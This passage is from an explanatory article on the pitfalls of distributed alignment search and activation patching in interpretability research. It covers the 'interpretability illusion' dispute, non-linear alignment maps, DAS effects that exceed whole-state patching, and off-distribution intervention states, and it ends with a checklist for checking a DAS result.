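| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does not change the output, but patching along a mix of the two works as well as patching unit 3. The two runs differ along the mixed direction only because unit 1 differs. The patch adds that difference along the same direction, which raises units 1 and 2 by 2 each. The increase in unit 2 then adds 4 to the output. No input to this network would produce that state. DAS scores a direction only by its effect on the output, so it scores the mix as highly as unit 3.

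Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. A few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position in the sentence, and the name movers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The team nevertheless trained a DAS direction for the names' order on this block's 3,072 hidden activations, and another on the residual stream after the layer.

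They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They mainly measured how far the patch reduced the gap in logits (the model's raw scores) between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction removes the average preference for the right name, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that change |
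|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, while copying one trained direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect anything later. When the team removed the trained direction's component in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in a similar test, which kept only the part that the name movers can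 read.

The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. In another check, the team trained a direction on an MLP block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The effect was larger than with the original direction. So the effect seems to depend more on the block's position, between heads that write the signal and heads that read it, than on what the block has learned. The team expects similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components.

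They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although copying the whole MLP layer had hardly any effect. The same mechanism may explain why, in model editing, a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact even if that layer doesn't seem to store it.

The team recommends checking three things besides the effect of a trained direction:

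- Patch the whole component, and patch the connected part of the direction alone.
- Compare how strongly the connected and disconnected parts differ between the two kinds of input. A dormant part will hardly differ.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

DAS is safer to run on the residual stream because everything earlier components contribute at that token has to pass through it. In the direction trained there, only the contributions from heads known to send the position signal depended on the order of the names. This direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78, far above chance, with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention.

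### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the connected-part test would label even unit 3, the real pathway in the three-unit network, an illusion. The output depends on the hidden state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of unit 3's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the way to 5.

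The 20% depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. If the researcher scales it back to length 1, patching along it gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore doesn't make the loss larger in this network, contrary to a footnote in the reply. But the mix of units 1 and 2 also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as unit 3. So neither version of the test can separate the real pathway from the imitation here. This supports the reply's broader point that a direction the network really uses can have a disconnected part, because ordinary activity can vary along disconnected directions.

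The labels in this example are also somewhat arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that rotating the hidden layer turns the mix into the pathway and makes the other two axes disconnected and dormant. They argue that this objection is weaker for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to combine activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

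Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In their own DAS work on the language model Alpaca, accuracy was around 85% even on unfamiliar inputs. Makelov's team had anticipated this objection, explaining that several heads write and read the position signal, so changing one component may shift the logits a lot without changing the answer.

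Neither side's argument changes the result for the whole layer. Copying the whole layer from the source run moves the answer slightly the wrong way, so on balance GPT-2 doesn't use it to pass on the names' order in these sentences. Two subspaces in the layer could both carry the signal and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer. Wu's team would regard a well-supported case as latent causal structure in the network. That reasonably describes what the network could do after an edit, but it doesn't support the claim that the network normally uses the direction.

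Atticus Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the peer-reviewed version of the illusion paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" in its title.

### Flexible maps fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activations, so it assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the researcher replaces the rotation with any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that some such function will make any network match any algorithm perfectly, under assumptions that include the following:

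- Different inputs lead to different states at every layer (input-injectivity).
- The states of every layer can lead to every possible output (output-surjectivity).
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The first assumption roughly means that a state identifies its input, so a flexible enough function can compute any of the algorithm's variables from the state and store it on a separate axis. After the researcher swaps that variable's value, the inverse function has to produce a state that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the second assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The function can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

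This can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On the matching-pairs task from the original DAS paper, non-linear maps scored above 80% in random networks. In the original experiments, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

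A high score with a linear map is more informative than one with an unrestricted map, because the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps and they can fail. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. A linear search would miss that information, while an unrestricted one would "find" it whether or not the network used it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict the maps between these two extremes.

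They found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as Pythia trained, which suggests a partial remedy. A researcher could report the simplest map that works on the trained network and the simplest one that works on a random network, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes on real and random labels. Linear maps need a comparison with random networks too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a finding from CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, that DAS has an effect even in a newly initialized model.

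### When a part has more effect than the whole

On CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching at the same kinds of location. This is odd because the whole state includes the direction that DAS found. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether the extra effect comes from the network or from training the direction.

They measured each effect as a change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer (the source answer's logit minus the base answer's). The total effect T is the change from replacing the whole input, and G is the change from patching the whole state at one location. G exactly equals T at the readout, which is the last layer's state at the last token, because the output depends only on that state.

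In one of their tasks, the two inputs were a positive and a negative movie review. In six small models, copying the DAS direction at the readout from the negative review moved the model's answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the positive review with the negative one (the total effect).

To see how this can happen, write Δ = s − b for the difference between the two states, and w for the gradient of the log odds, which measures how quickly they rise as the state moves in each direction. For small changes, patching along a direction d has the effect

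e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

and patching the whole state has the effect G = w·Δ. If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the space, then

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … = w·Δ = G

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others add up to a negative number.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch has the largest effect because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs, and the perpendicular patch would move it back. So the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction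 has an effect of 0.5, which is another case of the disconnected-and-dormant combination.

The possible excess grows with the angle θ between Δ and w. If all input pairs share the same w, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(1 + 1/cos θ) × G

On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout, while the formula gives 3.3 degrees. The angle is large because most of the difference between the two states doesn't affect the answer.

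The training objective determines how much of this room DAS uses. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so training favors directions with larger effects. In fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers retrained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that is smallest when the effect equals T. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. With the squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

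The excess could also have come from a second difference between the inputs that counteracted the change in the answer when the researchers patched the whole state. For example, CausalGym's subject–verb agreement tasks can change the subject from "minister" to "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differed only in number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations.

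Earlier in the network, one location usually carries only part of the total effect, so the DAS effect there should be compared with G. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded G at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the six small models. DAS trained with squared error toward T also exceeded G, by a median of 0.09T, but when the target was G, the result was close to G. Researchers therefore have to measure G before they can apply this remedy, and once they have, the size of the DAS effect adds little information about the location.

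Much of the excess came from attention. When the researchers froze the attention patterns at their base-run values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect. A trained direction can apparently make the last token attend to a word it would otherwise mostly ignore.

### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following for any learned effect e:

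1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect. Call this G*.
2. Report e/G* with a confidence interval. If the interval lies above 1, don't count the excess as extra evidence about the location.
3. If e is clearly positive but G* isn't, don't treat e as evidence that the network uses the location.

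They also recommend measuring e with attention frozen in every case. For a trained direction, all of this takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs. These results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows use a movie review and the last uses a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination, with effects as multiples of T:

| Location | e | G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
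| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

If we mapped only DAS effects, "cherished" at layer 10 would look like the most important word in the table, but whole-state patching suggests that "sweet" at layer 8 matters about five times as much. The last row is an extreme case, since the median DAS effect was only 0.04T across the 4,300 locations where DAS had an effect and whole-state patching had no clear positive one.

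A direction with a ratio above 1 can still be right. Makelov's residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and several other tests supported it. In the three-unit network, the imitation has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so a wrong direction can have a ratio of 1.

Whole-state patching is also a poor reference when the algorithm requires one variable to change while others stay the same. In the RAVEL test, for instance, copying the whole state from "Tokyo" into "Paris" would change the language as well as the country. G* includes at most two parts of the sentence, so it can miss an effect spread over three or more.

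### States that the model never reaches on its own

The three-unit patch worked by creating a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly create such states. Suppose a network's natural states for one class fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk at a distance of 1.41 from the center. The team also found unnatural states in real models after three common interventions: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching with a large-scale version of DAS.

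Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when the edit adds something that the next weight matrix maps to zero. They call it pernicious if the edit activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or changes behavior in a way the experiment doesn't measure. The distinction depends on the claim being tested, because the same edit can be harmless for a claim about the final output but misleading for one about an intermediate layer.

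They tried adding a loss that pulls edited states toward natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of DAS, and a modified version improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They call it a first step because it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike.

To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit turns on only when a particular combination of activations exceeds the highest value that combination reached on any test prompt, so the units stay inactive in ordinary runs but an intervention can activate them. If an intervention produces the intended answer, but switching off the planted units flips that answer,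 the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". Measuring how far the edited state lay from ordinary states at the patched location did not reliably identify wrong-mechanism successes. The distance to the nearest ordinary state had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Values below 0.5 mean that these successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones were. Even a small edit can be misleading, and a DAS edit along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural states.

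In their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of each MLP neuron in the layers after the edit, at the last token, in ordinary runs that give the same answer. Then they repeat the edited run, force each neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If the answer depended on unusual neuron activity, the preference should shrink.

| How the planted pathway acts | AUROC of the clamping test |
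|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their usual range | 0.82–1.00 |
| Every neuron stays in range, but the combination is unusual (three larger models) | 0.39–0.70 |

The good results in the first row partly follow from the test's design, because those pathways produce exactly the kind of activity that the test removes. The second row covers a more realistic case, and its results are much worse. Replacing each layer's activity with the closest pattern typical of ordinary runs raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on "is" and "are". On the pronoun task, the improved test still scored close to chance for Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

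DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with detectable pathways planted, those pathways supplied most of the preference for the answer in 81% to 100% of its successes. When they also barred DAS from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the directions of greatest variance, it still succeeded, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of unrestricted DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it didn't fix the restricted version.

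The experiment used planted pathways, so it doesn't show how often DAS finds similar ones in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on "is" and "are" depended on such neurons when they restricted DAS at the last token. These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, since nobody knows the right mechanism. The low rates in the other models are reassuring about pathways that push neurons out of range, but the test would probably miss many that don't.

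These low rates are consistent with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that DAS effects are too large at most locations, because the clamping test detects only unusual MLP activity, and much of the excess runs through attention. A trained direction could also move the answer further than it should while every neuron stays within its normal range. The clamping test therefore can't replace comparing the effect with whole-state patching.

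### A checklist for a DAS result

The first three checks are cheap once the researcher has a trained direction, and most others need extra runs or training.

| What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The location, the number of dimensions, the type of map and the training loss | The map is non-linear, and nobody tried it on a random network. |
| Both accuracy and the change in logits, on new names and wordings | The effect shrinks sharply on new inputs. |
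| The effect of whole-state patching on the same pairs | It is zero or negative, or much smaller than the DAS effect. |
| The effect with attention frozen | Most of the DAS effect disappears, while the whole-state effect remains. |
| For a direction inside an MLP block, the effect of its connected part | Most of the effect disappears, although this can also happen to a direction the network uses. |
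| The effect with later neurons held in their usual ranges | The answer changes back. |
| The result of the same search on a network with random weights | The score is about as high. |
| The result with a loss aimed at the whole-state effect | The direction changes completely, or no longer works on new inputs. |
| The components that write to and read from the subspace | No earlier component writes a different value to it when the variable changes. |
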